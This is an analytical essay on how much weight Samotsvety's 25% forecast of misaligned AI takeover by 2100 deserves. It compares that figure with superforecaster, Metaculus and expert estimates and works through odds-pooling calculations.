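People who have practised scoring their own forecasts are less likely to give a careless number, and careless numbers are common on this subject. When researchers asked the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer was 5% under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another. Samotsvety's members know that events they forecast at 5% should happen about one time in 20. They probably also know better than most experts how often their confident forecasts turn out wrong.

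The group also prepared by discussing Carlsmith's report section by section over a few weekly meetings, though members who were short of time only skimmed it or watched a presentation. That is more preparation than most people do before answering a survey on AI, but little compared with the work of researchers who study the question full-time.

The meetings don't seem to have pushed everyone towards one answer. When a commenter asked about the wide ranges in members' estimates, Lifland replied that they were common on questions this hard, and that a narrow range would have made him worry about herding. On some questions, he said, one or two people at each end were far from the rest, who were fairly close together. Samotsvety also says that by January 2023 its members had thought more about whether they mostly hear arguments from one side.

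Epoch AI's staff also rated the group highly. For a review of AI timelines, Epoch asked each team member how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this particular problem, and turned the answers into weights. Sevilla (2023), in *Literature review of TAI timelines*, reports that Samotsvety's forecast was rated highest among those based on judgment rather than a model. Calibration on AI matters more here than calibration in general, so Epoch asked the right question. But the ratings were opinions about a forecast of when AGI will arrive, which are weak evidence about whether AI will then take over. The staff also had ties to the group, which had made the forecast at their request and called them colleagues.

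### Reasons to give it less

Lifland has written that the group recruited some strong forecasters through social connections, which made it "a bit more EA-skewed". Effective altruists were discussing AI risk long before most other people, so those connections probably brought in members who already took it seriously. The gap between 14% for the five and perhaps 42% for the others is consistent with that. But the five aren't a clean control group. They had joined a group whose founders were worried about AI, they discussed the same report in the same meetings, and several have since become more involved in effective altruism.

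The same pattern appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The experts gave much higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters, and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending a meetup doesn't make someone wrong, and people may attend because they find the arguments convincing. But when forecasts follow social background this closely, skill at predicting visa statistics doesn't show which background leads to better answers.

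Readers also can't check the reasoning behind the AI takeover forecasts. Scoblic could challenge the nuclear forecast step by step only because the group had published its steps, and it didn't do that for takeover. Lifland's 35% comes with an explanation, but that covers only one of the eleven forecasts.

Forecasters have had no feedback yet on their AI takeover estimates, whereas those who forecast AI benchmarks learned from the surprises of 2022. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The tournament's organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. Skill at predicting other people's opinions is a poor proxy for accuracy about AI, but these results don't support a high estimate.

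### Lifland's ranking and the Metaculus objection

Lifland said how far he would defer to different sources on AI risk, in this order:

1. Individuals with great judgment who have spent a very long time forecasting AI risk, such as Ajeya Cotra and Carlsmith.
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts.
3. A combined forecast from superforecasters.
4. AI experts with great judgment who haven't spent as long on forecasting this risk.
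5. Everything else, which he would give little weight.

He admitted to bias in ranking his group above the superforecasters, and he was least sure about the AI experts, who he thought could rank anywhere from second to fourth. He gave first place for time spent on the problem, and neither of the people he named there earned it in a forecasting tournament. Following his ranking would also lower an estimate of 25%, since Carlsmith's original report gave 5%, though for 2070 rather than 2100.

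A commenter on the EA Forum objected that Metaculus put the risk at 2–2.5%, about a tenth of Samotsvety's figure, and asked whether forecasting such risks was unreliable. Lifland replied that he gave Metaculus little weight on AI. He argued that its scoring rewards shallow forecasts on huge numbers of questions, and guessed that fewer than 20% of those forecasting AI there had done anything equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus also combines forecasts from anyone who signs up, and its separate forecast that favours people with good records scored only slightly higher than the community's, at 0.438 against 0.426 on yes/no questions when they closed (higher is better). Lifland also warned readers not to overestimate the precision of his own group's numbers, and told them to treat these as "a few data points among many".

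The gap is partly due to differences between the questions. The Metaculus figure came from a series about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, while a takeover could leave most people alive. The gap has also narrowed. In a later comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, the Metaculus figure for 2100 was 3.99%, and one of the forecasters Samotsvety quoted in 2024 gave 5%.

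Lifland's point about effort is plausible for Metaculus but doesn't explain why other careful forecasters gave low numbers too.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Misaligned takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
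| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1% |

The tournament's superforecasters had four months to discuss the questions, and Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed the same report that Samotsvety had discussed. Effort varied in the tournament. Participants complained about low-effort answers, and one remembered a teammate who believed that humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Still, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

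Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then ran a smaller, more intensive project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, so more time on the question doesn't lead everyone to a high estimate.

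Expectations about the speed of AI progress explain part of the disagreement. Superforecasters in the tournament badly underestimated AI progress, which gives some reason to doubt their low figures. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate for extinction more than quadrupled, to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, found a similar effect among experts. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Assuming faster progress raises these estimates about fivefold, which closes much but not all of the gap to Samotsvety's figure. Machine-learning researchers are also divided, with 48% in a 2022 survey giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Lifland gives such surveys little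 weight because researchers' answers change a lot with the wording, while Yagudin said they inform his forecasts.

### What extra weight would change

Suppose someone combines Samotsvety's 25% with another group's 1%, about what the superforecasters gave for Carlsmith's argument. The odds are 0.3333 and 0.0101. With equal weight, their geometric mean is √(0.3333 × 0.0101) = 0.058, or a probability of 5.5%. With double weight on Samotsvety, its odds count twice and the cube root of the product is 0.104, or a probability of 9.4%. The table repeats the calculation with the 14% from the five members who weren't highly engaged effective altruists.

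| Samotsvety's figure | Equal weight | Double weight |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.5% | 9.4% |
| 14% | 3.9% | 6.1% |

Doubling the group's weight adds 3.9 percentage points to the combined estimate. The gap between the group's own 25% and 14% estimates is 11 points, nearly three times as large. In odds, the two changes are about the same size. Doubling the weight multiplies the combined odds by 1.8, and the odds at 25% are about twice the odds at 14%. Someone who gives the group double weight but uses the 14% estimate gets 6.1%, close to the 5.5% they would get with equal weights and the 25% estimate.

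Double weight is also generous. If two groups make independent errors, the best weights are inversely proportional to their squared errors. On Foretell, Sempere and Yagudin beat the crowd by about as much as a forecaster with a typical error of 13 points would beat a crowd with a typical error of 20, which would justify a weight of 20² ÷ 13², or about 2.4. Double weight is therefore right only if most of the founders' advantage over a rather inattentive crowd carries over to eleven people forecasting AI takeover, compared with superforecasters. If a quarter of it carried over, the weight would be about 1.3 and the combined estimate 6.8%.

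The choice of averaging formula affects the combined estimate more than doubling Samotsvety's weight does. At equal weight, the geometric mean of odds for Samotsvety's 25% and the other estimate of 1% is about 5.5%, while the simple average is 13%. Doubling Samotsvety's weight raises the simple average to 17%.
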